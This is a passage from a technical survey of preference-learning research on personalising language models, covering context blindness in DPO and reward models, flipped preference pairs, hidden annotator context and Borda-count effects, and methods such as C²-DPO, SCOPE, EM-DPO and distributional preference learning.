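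*PairPref* poses a problem for all three views. The preference was in the prompt, so supplying information was not enough. Neither training method automatically teaches a model when to set a preference aside. If the preferred answer in every DPO training pair follows the profile, the data contain no exceptions to learn from. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to always follow the profile if the reward model always gives points for personalisation, as Zhu and colleagues' does. Both methods would need training cases in which the better answer ignores the profile.

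### Prompting with real users

The largest experiment with real people favours training. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four systems built on Llama models without knowing which was which: a model trained with P-DPO on everyone's ratings, with learned tokens for each person; a model trained with ordinary DPO on the pooled ratings; a generic model; and a generic model with a profile of the user in its prompt.

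| System | Chosen after the first answer (%) | Final rating relative to the generic model (0–100 scale) | First answer's average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8 | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5 | +4.3 | 355 |
| Generic model | 22.0 | 0 | 306 |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 | 262 |

Prompting the model with a user's profile made it less popular than giving it no information about the user. Length explained much of this difference, since an extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found no significant penalty for prompting in people's choices and rankings, though P-DPO kept a significant lead over the generic model. P-DPO beat pooled DPO by only 1.5 points, so most of its benefit came from learning what people like in general.

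These results weaken the claim that prompting can replace training, but the experiment didn't test the kind of prompting that Rezk and colleagues recommend. The prompts contained demographic details, and some also included a written summary of the person's preferences, but none gave examples of the person's past choices. The experiment also didn't include a system trained by reinforcement learning on the same ratings.

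Kirk and colleagues' other finding supports the complaint about measurement. They had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same four conversations. Its rankings matched the systems' average popularity almost perfectly, but it picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for finding the better system overall but poor at judging whether an answer suits a particular person. The main results of Zhao and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues both depend on simulated users.

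### How earlier training affects prompting

A prompt works only as well as the model can follow it, and that ability comes from training. Singh and colleagues, for instance, found that past choices in the prompt helped much more when they trained a model to use them. But *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that, in three model families, current post-training can make a model harder to steer with its prompt. It suggests that a model without post-training may sometimes match a particular user better.

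Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, produced this damage deliberately. They trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. The models followed these instructions well at first, but progressively worse as training continued. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model made the decline worse under DPO and RLHF.

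In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the worst-affected Llama models to identify the matching answer for both sides, their success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and they largely kept their trained default. The experiment is extreme, because every label favoured one side and no training prompt mentioned a user. Still, it shows that prompting may work poorly because of what earlier training removed. It can't show whether DPO or reinforcement learning removes more, because they ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

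## Whether the DPO loss makes a model use the context

A DPO model can use Ana's profile when it is in the prompt, but it won't necessarily do so. The models in *PairPref* relied on a stored preference too often. The opposite failure is context blindness, in which a model ranks two answers the same way whoever is asking.

Every DPO comparison uses a single context. For one of Ana's pairs, the loss uses the probabilities of the detailed and the short answer, both given Ana's profile. It never compares the detailed answer's probability given Ana's profile with its probability given Ben's. Training therefore teaches a model to use the profile only as far as the profile helps it rank the two answers.

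### What it costs to ignore the user

Suppose that many users judge the same two answers and a share $p$ of them prefers the first. For simplicity, each user always gives the same verdict. The margin $m$ is the first answer's implicit reward minus the second's. A model that ignores context has the same margin for everyone, so its average loss is

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m) - p$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = p$. The best single margin and the loss that remains are therefore

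$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad L(m^*) = H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the labels in nats. A model that uses the context can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by giving each user a large enough margin in the right direction. Using the context can therefore lower the loss by at most $H(p)$, compared with the best model that doesn't use it.

The table also shows how strongly training pushes a context-blind model to distinguish between users. If the model raises the margin by a small amount $a$ for users who prefer the first answer and lowers it by $a$ for the rest, the loss initially falls at a rate of $2p(1-p)$.

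| Share preferring the first answer | Best single margin | Loss when ignoring context | Initial push to separate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.480 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.199 | 0.095 |
| 1 | no finite limit | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss starts at 0.693. If users split 60–40 over which response they prefer, a model that ignores their profiles can hardly improve on that, so nearly all the reduction has to come from using the profiles. If they split 95–5, the model can remove 71% of the loss without looking at the profiles, and if everyone agrees, the profiles don't help reduce the loss at all.

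The loss can be small even when the model serves a minority of users badly. Suppose 95% of users are like Ana and the rest are like Ben. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the earlier reference model, which writes the detailed answer 20% of the time, a margin of 2.94 makes the trained model write it 99% of the time for both Ana and Ben.

Noise in people's choices further weakens the incentive to use the context. In the original example, Ana picks the detailed answer only 73% of the time and Ben 27%. With equal numbers of users like each, the lowest possible loss is 0.693 for a model that ignores the context and 0.582 for one that uses it to identify the user, a difference of 0.111. If 95% of users are like Ana, the difference is only 0.022.

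The calculation also assumes that the same pair appears with many users. In many datasets, each question appears only once, with one person's label, so a large network can fit the labels by memorising which answer was preferred. Flipped pairs, in which the same two answers appear in both orders of preference, prevent this because the model must use the context to determine which order is right.

This helps explain why Dong and colleagues' reward models differed much more on the dataset built around opposite tastes than on the one where users mostly agree.

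### Image models that learned little from the image

The early evidence for context blindness comes from models that answer questions about pictures, where the context is an image rather than a user. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs with their images, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images did about as well, or slightly better, on MMHalBench, a benchmark that checks answers for invented details.

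They conclude that DPO had taught the model preferences that did not depend on the image, and suggest that the model may neglect other parts of a prompt in the same way. The entropy calculation offers a likely reason. The model can rank a pair of answers without using the image if it can recognise the preferred answer from its wording and no other image in the data reverses the ranking.

Their remedy adds a comparison across contexts. It takes the preferred answer and contrasts its implicit reward given the original image, $c$, with its implicit reward given a degraded one, $c'$:

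$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,c')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,c')}\right)$$

The degraded image is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. A further term pushes the preferred answer's implicit reward above zero, because DPO can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely. With the two additions, Bunny's score on MMHalBench rose from 2.28 under DPO to 2.96 out of 6, and the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 56% to 42%. On another benchmark, AMBER, the share of each picture's objects mentioned in the answers also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%, so some of the improvement there may come from answers that cover less of the picture.

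The same term could compare the detailed answer's implicit reward given Ana's profile with its implicit reward given Ben's. But their choices show only how each of them ranks the answers, so somebody would have to judge whether the detailed answer suits Ana better than it suits Ben. Images don't require a separate judgement, because it is safe to assume that a description fits the whole picture better than it fits a fragment.

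### Rewarding a larger margin

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, avoid this problem by comparing margins. Their context is an image with a written caption. The preferred answer describes the image accurately, and the rejected one mentions things that aren't there. They measure how much the margin shrinks when they remove the caption and keep the image, and call the difference the contextual preference gain:

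$$\mathrm{CPG} = m(x,c) - m(x,c')$$

Here $m$ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Each margin compares two answers under the same context, as in ordinary DPO. Across several models, a higher gain was associated with fewer hallucinations. The gains were concentrated near zero for DPO, SimPO and RDPO (a variant that corrects for answer length).

Their method, context-calibrated DPO or C²-DPO, adds the gain to the loss:

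$$-\log\sigma\big(m(x,c)\big) \;-\; \lambda_c\log\sigma\big(m(x,c)-m(x,c')\big)\;-\;\lambda_u\log\sigma\big(m(x,c')\big)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The middle term rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it. A model could satisfy this term alone by ranking the answers wrongly whenever the caption is missing, so the last term trains it to rank the accurate answer higher in that case too. The table shows the percentage of responses with hallucinated objects on the Object HalBench benchmark.

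| Training | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.7 | 16.1 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 | 6.0 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8 | 1.6 |

C²-DPO beats DPO with captions by about one percentage point on each model, a relative reduction of 36% for Qwen. Ko and colleagues also report a 60% reduction in hallucinated mentions for Qwen, but the figures in their table, 1.6 and 1.0, give 37.5%. C²-DPO's advantage was larger when they randomly masked half of the captions during training, with hallucinations in 13.0% of responses under DPO and 8.4% under C²-DPO.

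The same table is a reason to interpret a gain near zero cautiously. Adding captions to ordinary DPO cut LLaVA's rate from 27.4% to 5.9%, far more than the new loss did. The captions evidently helped during training, even though removing them afterwards barely changed the margins. Since the image remains in the prompt, the trained model may get the same information from it.

The ablation also casts some doubt on the idea that raising the gain is what reduces hallucination. When Ko and colleagues added only the middle term, Qwen's hallucination rate rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, and LLaVA's stayed at 5.9%. Adding only the last term made both models worse, and they improved only when both terms were added.

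In a test without images, C²-DPO raised a small Qwen2.5 model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.1% to 25.9%. But the degraded context was an empty prompt, so the test measured whether the model answers the question it was given. It did not involve a user profile.

The method's requirements conflict when users disagree. Ana's pair requires the detailed answer to rank first without a profile, while Ben's requires the short one. Because the loss only penalises violations, an even split leads to a compromise margin of zero when no profile is present. The gain for each user then equals the ordinary DPO margin, so the middle term duplicates the DPO loss. An evenly flipped pair therefore already provides the incentive to use the profile that C²-DPO adds. The middle term would matter more where users mostly agree, but there the last term also shifts the profile-free ranking towards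 the majority's preference.

### Learning when to trust a hint

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) studies context given as text, such as a hint, a search result or a retrieved document. Its benchmark, MIST, presents each of 1,000 questions in four ways: alone, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. The main measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without added text but gets wrong after a misleading hint. It was 10.5% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

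To train smaller models, they collected cases in which a misleading hint had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and they used the right answer as preferred and the wrong one as rejected. Their method, SCOPE, uses these pairs with all four kinds of context, in equal proportions, and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. They compared it with DPO trained only on the misleading prompts, and with SFT on the preferred answers in all four contexts.

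| Training | Qwen3-4B: no hint | Qwen3-4B: correct hint | Qwen3-4B: misled | Llama-3.2-3B: no hint | Llama-3.2-3B: correct hint | Llama-3.2-3B: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.5 | 98.1 | 35.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 31.5 |
| SFT | 93.4 | 96.7 | 17.4 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 20.4 |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 91.7 | 95.4 | 19.1 | 70.9 | 56.4 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 98.1 | 16.3 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 20.6 |

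The first two columns for each model give accuracy, and the third gives the share misled. SCOPE roughly halves that share for Qwen and cuts it by a third for Llama, without lowering accuracy elsewhere. SFT protects against misleading hints about as well, but loses some accuracy when the hints are correct.

After training only on misleading hints, Llama scored 14.5 points lower with a correct hint than with none. A model that had learned to ignore hints would score the same in both cases, so Llama had probably learned to go against them. In its training data, the answer that matched the hint always lost, and this rule was enough to rank every pair. DPO can therefore teach a model to depend on context when that helps distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one, even if the dependence is harmful. Qwen did not show the same effect, and each result comes from a single fixed seed.

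SCOPE's own data contain no such incentive. The same answer is preferred in all four contexts (the last row of the entropy table), so a model could bring the loss to zero while ignoring every hint. Llama could already benefit from good hints before training, although the name "selective trust" suggests that it learned to tell good hints from bad. Correct hints raised its accuracy by 9.0 points before training and by 8.0 afterwards. SCOPE's balanced data seem to have preserved this ability while reducing the harm from bad hints.

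SCOPE's pairs would train a model to give Ana and Ben the same answer if they were applied unchanged to personalisation. A factual question has one right answer whatever the document says, whereas a user's profile can change which answer is better. The idea of matched contexts still applies, provided that the ranking of the answers reverses where the users' preferences do.

### Making the order depend on the context

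An early attempt to condition DPO on a score shows what can go wrong when the order stays fixed. In *Unified Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) tested this method, ConDPO, on LLaMA-13B. During training, they added to the prompt a number between 0 and 1 for how safe and readable the answer was. At test time, they set the number to 1.0, the maximum, expecting safe and readable answers.

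The number made almost no difference. On the most unsafe prompts, the measure of safety violations was 50.2 for DPO and 51.5 for ConDPO, where lower is better. The readability score was 0.29 for DPO and 0.28 for ConDPO. Overall quality, as judged by GPT-4, was slightly higher for ConDPO (39.4) than for DPO (36.1), but the difference was within the margin of error.

Badrinath and colleagues suggest that the data were unsuitable. Fewer than 5% of the training answers were unsafe. By their criteria, the preferred answer was less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs and less readable in 54.1%. Another likely cause is that the labels were fixed. People had chosen the preferred answer without seeing the score, and it stayed preferred whatever score the prompt contained, so the model could ignore the score without increasing its loss.

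*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) conditions DPO on scores by turning each pair into two training examples. Each example's prompt specifies the score of one of the two answers, and that answer wins, so the order is reversed when the prompt specifies the rejected answer's score. These are flipped pairs in which the prompt specifies a score instead of a user. With scores for five qualities in the prompt, the method outperformed SimPO and other strong methods applied to the same Llama-3-8B model. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so the contrast with ConDPO is suggestive at most.

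*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) applies a related idea to image generators. Its training examples include labels for which image wins on each of several qualities, so pairs with conflicting labels can be used. The accuracy of the reward models that produce these labels limits the quality of the result.

With real users, flipped pairs exist only if people with different tastes have judged the same answers. Otherwise developers have to construct them. *CARL* (2026), on planning under constraints, generates one answer with the constraints in the prompt and another without them, and prefers the first if it is valid. Developers could adapt this to users by generating one answer for Ana and one for Ben, then using each as the rejected answer in the other's context. Jin and colleagues' success with other users' reviews as rejected answers suggests that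 this could work.

Such pairs do appear to make a DPO-trained model use the profile. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment with the Anthropic dialogues, training on both orders improved personalisation but reduced quality. The DPO loss allows a model to use the context, but does little to encourage this unless the pairs require it.

### Reward models can ignore the user too

The entropy calculation gives no reason to prefer reinforcement learning to DPO, because a Bradley-Terry reward model minimises the same logistic loss. If the reward model ignores the user and 95% of users prefer the detailed answer, its best score difference is again 2.94. A model that reinforcement learning trains to the optimum on those scores will write the detailed answer for Ben 99% of the time, as the DPO model did.

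Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset on which this shortcut fails. In each of its more than 20,000 paired examples, the preference between the same two answers reverses when the context changes, so a model that ignores the context can be right only half the time. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other for the effect on the food industry.

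Existing preference models improved when they received the context but did not fully use it. After training on the reversals, a reward model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on the datasets tested. The dataset is easier than real life, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote it under instructions designed to make the better answer clear once the context is known. Still, the result shows that a reward model that ignores context has the same remedy as DPO, which is training on pairs that require the model to use the context.

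Pitis and colleagues also separate a reward model's error into two parts. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in reward between two answers in context $c$, $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate of it, and $\hat c$ the context that the system has inferred. Then

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first part is the error the model would make even with the right context, and the second is the effect of inferring the wrong context. For a context-blind model the second part is always zero, since its scores don't depend on $\hat c$. If Ana's true difference is 1 and Ben's is −1, but the model gives both a difference of 0, its error is 1 for each, and a better profile won't reduce it.

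A reward model can also use the context incorrectly. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that had a user's past choices in the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history and left the text unchanged, so the history now described someone with the opposite tastes. Yet 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

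The models did use the history. On one dataset, including it raised a Qwen model's accuracy on the training data from 48.44% to 97.06%, and a Llama model's from 49.55% to 99.81%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before. If Ana's history is full of questions about anatomy, a model can identify her kind of user from those questions and predict her choices without using the answers she chose before. Conflicting labels can therefore force a model to use the context without ensuring that it uses the user's past choices.

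Even a perfect model would leave some predictions unchanged in this test, because people with opposite tastes may both prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one. But that can hardly explain the result on data where accuracy without the history was close to chance. DPO models with past choices in the prompt could learn the same shortcut, and the test would work equally well on them.

Rewording the prompt did not help, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues changed how the history enters the model. Their method, P-TTT, uses each past choice to adjust a small set of the reward model's weights:

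$$W_u = W_0 + \eta\sum_i v\,(k_i^+-k_i^-)^\top$$

Here $W_0$ contains the shared weights and $W_u$ the user's own. The vectors $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ are the model's internal summaries of the chosen and rejected answers, $v$ is a direction derived from the part of the model that outputs the reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. When the model scores a new answer with summary $k$, the history shifts its output along $v$ in proportion to $\sum_i (k_i^+-k_i^-)^\top k$. The sign of the shift depends on whether the answer resembles Ana's past choices more than her past rejections. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the whole adjustment, so the adjustment now depends on the labels. P-TTT was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier methods.

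Reinforcement learning, like DPO, can give the policy only a weak incentive to serve a minority of users, even when the reward model accurately predicts every user's preferences. In the earlier toy example, with equal numbers of users like Ana and Ben, the best policy that distinguishes between them scores 0.66 on the reinforcement learning objective, and the best policy that treats them alike scores 0.50. If 95% of users are like Ana, the scores are 0.44 and 0.40, so ignoring Ben's preferences lowers the score by only about 0.04.

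Reinforcement learning can reward use of the context more directly. Amirizaniani and colleagues did this by subtracting the reward of an answer written without the user's history from the reward of an answer written with it. This method resembles the extra term in C²-DPO, and it also depends on where the preference signal comes from. If the reward model gives each answer the same score for Ana as for Ben, an answer written with the user's history earns extra reward only when it is better by a standard applied to all users.

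## What happens when the user's context is missing from the data

The models in the last section failed to use the context they were given. Often the data contains no context, because nobody recorded who made each choice or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effects of this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context most obviously includes the annotator's identity, but it can also include the day of the week or a lapse of attention.

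One example is an assistant that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the customers' choices makes the assistant mention the grants less. This saves the majority a little reading, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

### How pooling can reverse the average

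Suppose that 60% of users share Ben's taste, valuing the short answer about vaccines at 2 and the detailed one at 0. The other 40% share Ana's taste and value the short answer at 0 and the detailed one at 4. If everyone chooses according to Bradley-Terry, Ben's group picks the short answer 88.1% of the time and Ana's group 1.8% of the time. In the pooled data, the short answer wins

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)=53.6\%$$

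of its comparisons. Yet its mean value is only $0.6\times 2=1.2$, and the detailed answer's is $0.4\times 4=1.6$.

The two measures disagree because each comparison counts as one vote, however much is at stake. Ana's group cares twice as much as Ben's, but this raises the chance of choosing the favourite only from 88% to 98%.

A reward model trained on these labels scores the short answer $\ln(0.536/0.464)=0.14$ higher than the detailed one, when on average it should score 0.4 lower. The earlier reference model writes the detailed answer 20% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, DPO's optimum lowers that share to 16%, whereas training on the mean values would have raised it to 36%.

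### Why the learned ranking is a Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled ranking follows a voting rule from the 18th century, the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer $z$, drawn from the distribution $D$ that supplied the comparisons:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z\mid x)\big]$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry learning with hidden context ranks answers in exactly this order, given unlimited data and a model that can assign any reward to any answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which means that

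$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the model's prediction of how often $y$ wins. It is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward. The identity is much older than language models, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo. Like Bradley and Terry after him, Zermelo assumed that a single set of rewards generated the choices. The newer result is that the learned rewards still rank answers by Borda count when no such set exists.

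An answer can lose under this rule even if most people prefer it to every alternative. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, people always choose the answer they value more:

| Answer | Value to 60% of people | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Mean value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

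The first answer beats each of the others 60% of the time and has by far the highest mean, but the second ranks highest because it beats the third 90% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, which can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

Hidden context does not always do such damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer's value, the learned ranking matches the ranking by mean value. The damage occurs when some answers divide people more than others do, and answers that suit particular users are likely to be more divisive.

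### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and therefore the implicit reward, ranks answers by their Borda counts. Since the Borda count depends on $D$, the trained policy depends on which answers the developers sampled.

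In one example, one group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest mean value. When the first two answers are equally common and the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, DPO ranks the second above the first. If the third answer's share is 4% instead, DPO reverses that order, even though neither group's values have changed. More data of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

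Something similar can happen unintentionally, because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-duplicates in the sample can shift the learned rewards of the other answers.

Shirali and colleagues give two further examples of how DPO's target differs from the average reward:

- **Compromise.** A third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest mean reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count.
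- **Minority suppression.** For 90% of users, one answer is slightly better than another, by 1 to 0.5. The other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. Its mean reward is −0.1, against 0.5 for the alternative, but it still wins 56% of comparisons.

In the first example, DPO would barely favour medium summaries, because their Borda count is 50.2%, compared with 49.9% for the others. The bigger problem is that it would learn almost nothing from the strong preferences of two thirds of users.

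Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether this happens with real opinions. For one question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided them into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party, and estimated each group's reward for each option from how often the group chose it. When options were sampled evenly, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

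They chose this question to illustrate the problem. Across 1,519 questions, changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top choice in 136 (9%). In most cases the Borda ranking matched the ranking by average reward, possibly because the groups had answered similarly. The analysis may understate disagreement because it assigns the same rewards to everyone with the same party leaning. Even so, it suggests that pooling does serious harm on some questions but little on most.

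### What a little information about users can recover

Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across users as the goal for a single policy. Comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to an unknown constant. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. The goal is still debatable because Bradley-Terry infers the size of a preference from how consistently people choose, so someone who chooses consistently on a trivial matter appears to care about it a lot.

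Anonymous comparisons cannot, in general, reveal this average. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare an answer worth 0 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of users and −1 to the rest, which has a mean of 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, the mean would be −1, but users who always choose the answer they value more would still split evenly between the two.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem remains even when noisy choices would distinguish those two cases. Suppose only one user in 100 has any preference, and these users' rewards are 100 times larger than before. The mean reward is the same as if everyone had the original rewards, but nearly all the labels are random choices by users with no preference. As preferences become rarer and stronger, any fixed amount of data becomes useless.

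A small amount of information about users allows a partial correction. If $\bar\Delta$ is the mean difference in reward between two answers and $V$ is its variance across users, the pooled chance that the first wins is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Plain DPO in effect keeps only the first term. The variance can't be estimated reliably from anonymous labels unless the data link pairs of choices made by the same person. These links show whether people who prefer one answer do so consistently, without revealing who they are.

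In the example of Ana's and Ben's groups, $\bar\Delta$ is −0.4 for the short answer and $V$ is 8.64. The first term alone predicts that the short answer wins 40% of comparisons, and the full formula predicts 61%. The true figure is 53.6%, so the corrected formula correctly predicts that the short answer wins a majority, but overestimates its share when users disagree this strongly. In a small simulation with three user types, DPO favoured answers between the extremes, while the corrected version favoured the same answers as the optimal policy.

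With a label from every type of user on every pair, DPO can reach the right target exactly. The method is to train only on the pairs where all the types agree. Suppose that each pair goes to a panel of five, three from Ben's group and two from Ana's. The odds that all five choose the short answer rather than all choosing the detailed one are

$$e^{2+2+2-4-4}=e^{-2}$$

Dividing the exponent by five gives −0.4, exactly the difference in mean value. But only about one panel in 540 would be unanimous, so almost all the data would be discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that reaches the right target must discard every pair on which users disagree. Their practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores and use them to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the labels but requires knowing each annotator's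 type.

### Why three-way choices reveal hidden groups

A system might instead infer the groups from users' choices. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that this is impossible in general if each user makes a single choice between two answers, even with infinitely many users. In their proof, half of the users have one set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if every user were indifferent.

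The same cancellation can hide groups of unequal size. If 60% of users have one taste and 40% have its exact opposite, their pooled choices match those of a population in which 20% have the first taste and 80% are indifferent. The pooled choices therefore can't show whether users need two different models, as in the first population, or only one, as in the second.

Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can distinguish users who disagree from users who are indifferent. Suppose half of users value a short, a medium and a detailed answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Every two-way comparison splits evenly, as it would if all users were indifferent. In a three-way choice, the short and detailed answers get 44% of the votes each and the medium one gets 12%, whereas indifferent users would give each answer a third.

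Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics the general result that one choice from each user among three or more answers is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes. This holds if rewards are a weighted sum of known features of the answers, these features vary enough, users' tastes are unrelated to which answers they see, and some technical conditions are met. Many varied two-way choices by each user would also work, but the number required grows with the number of features, which could be very large for a realistic reward model.

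Their algorithm, EM-DPO, infers the groups while training a policy for each. It starts with several copies of the model and repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, it estimates the probability of belonging to each group from how well that group's copy predicts the annotator's choices.
2. It trains each copy with DPO on everybody's choices, weighting each annotator's by these probabilities.

If one copy of the model gives Ana's two recorded choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.4, the products are 0.56 and 0.12. If the groups are equally large, there is about an 82% chance that Ana belongs to the first copy's group.

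EM-DPO was tested on three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked new pairs correctly.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
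| DPO with the true groups and more data | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices help with the opposing pair, as the theory predicts, but the results are still far worse than when the groups are known. Part of the gain may also come from the extra information in each label, because picking the best of three answers provides two comparisons instead of one.

On a second dataset, based on opinion polls in four countries, each simulated user made 32 two-way choices. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy, ordinary DPO 73.0%, and DPO given the true countries 74.0%. Inferring the groups could hardly have helped much, since knowing them added only one percentage point to ordinary DPO's accuracy.

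### Telling disagreement from noise

Before looking for groups, developers need to know whether stable groups exist. An even split in the labels may mean that people have opposite tastes, that they choose at random, or that they have no preference and the form made them pick. Personalisation would help only in the first case, but *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous two-way labels can't distinguish the three.

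Asking the same person twice helps separate differences in taste from noise. In the example, two users picked at random disagree about the vaccine answers 50% of the time, but a user who judges the same pair twice gives conflicting answers only 14% of the time. If all the disagreement were noise, both figures would be 50%. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume that the repeated answers are independent given the person's taste, but people may remember what they chose, which would make their tastes look more stable than they are.

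Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect hidden context without any such extra labels. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), trains a reward model to output a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the output is a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

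where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ marks an answer that people judge inconsistently.

Distributional preference learning (DPL) was tested on Anthropic's dialogues, in which some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion behind each label. The text explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but 53% for the two combined, so DPL did detect the conflict.

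The estimates were also useful against jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one on 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of DPL, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, reduced this to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

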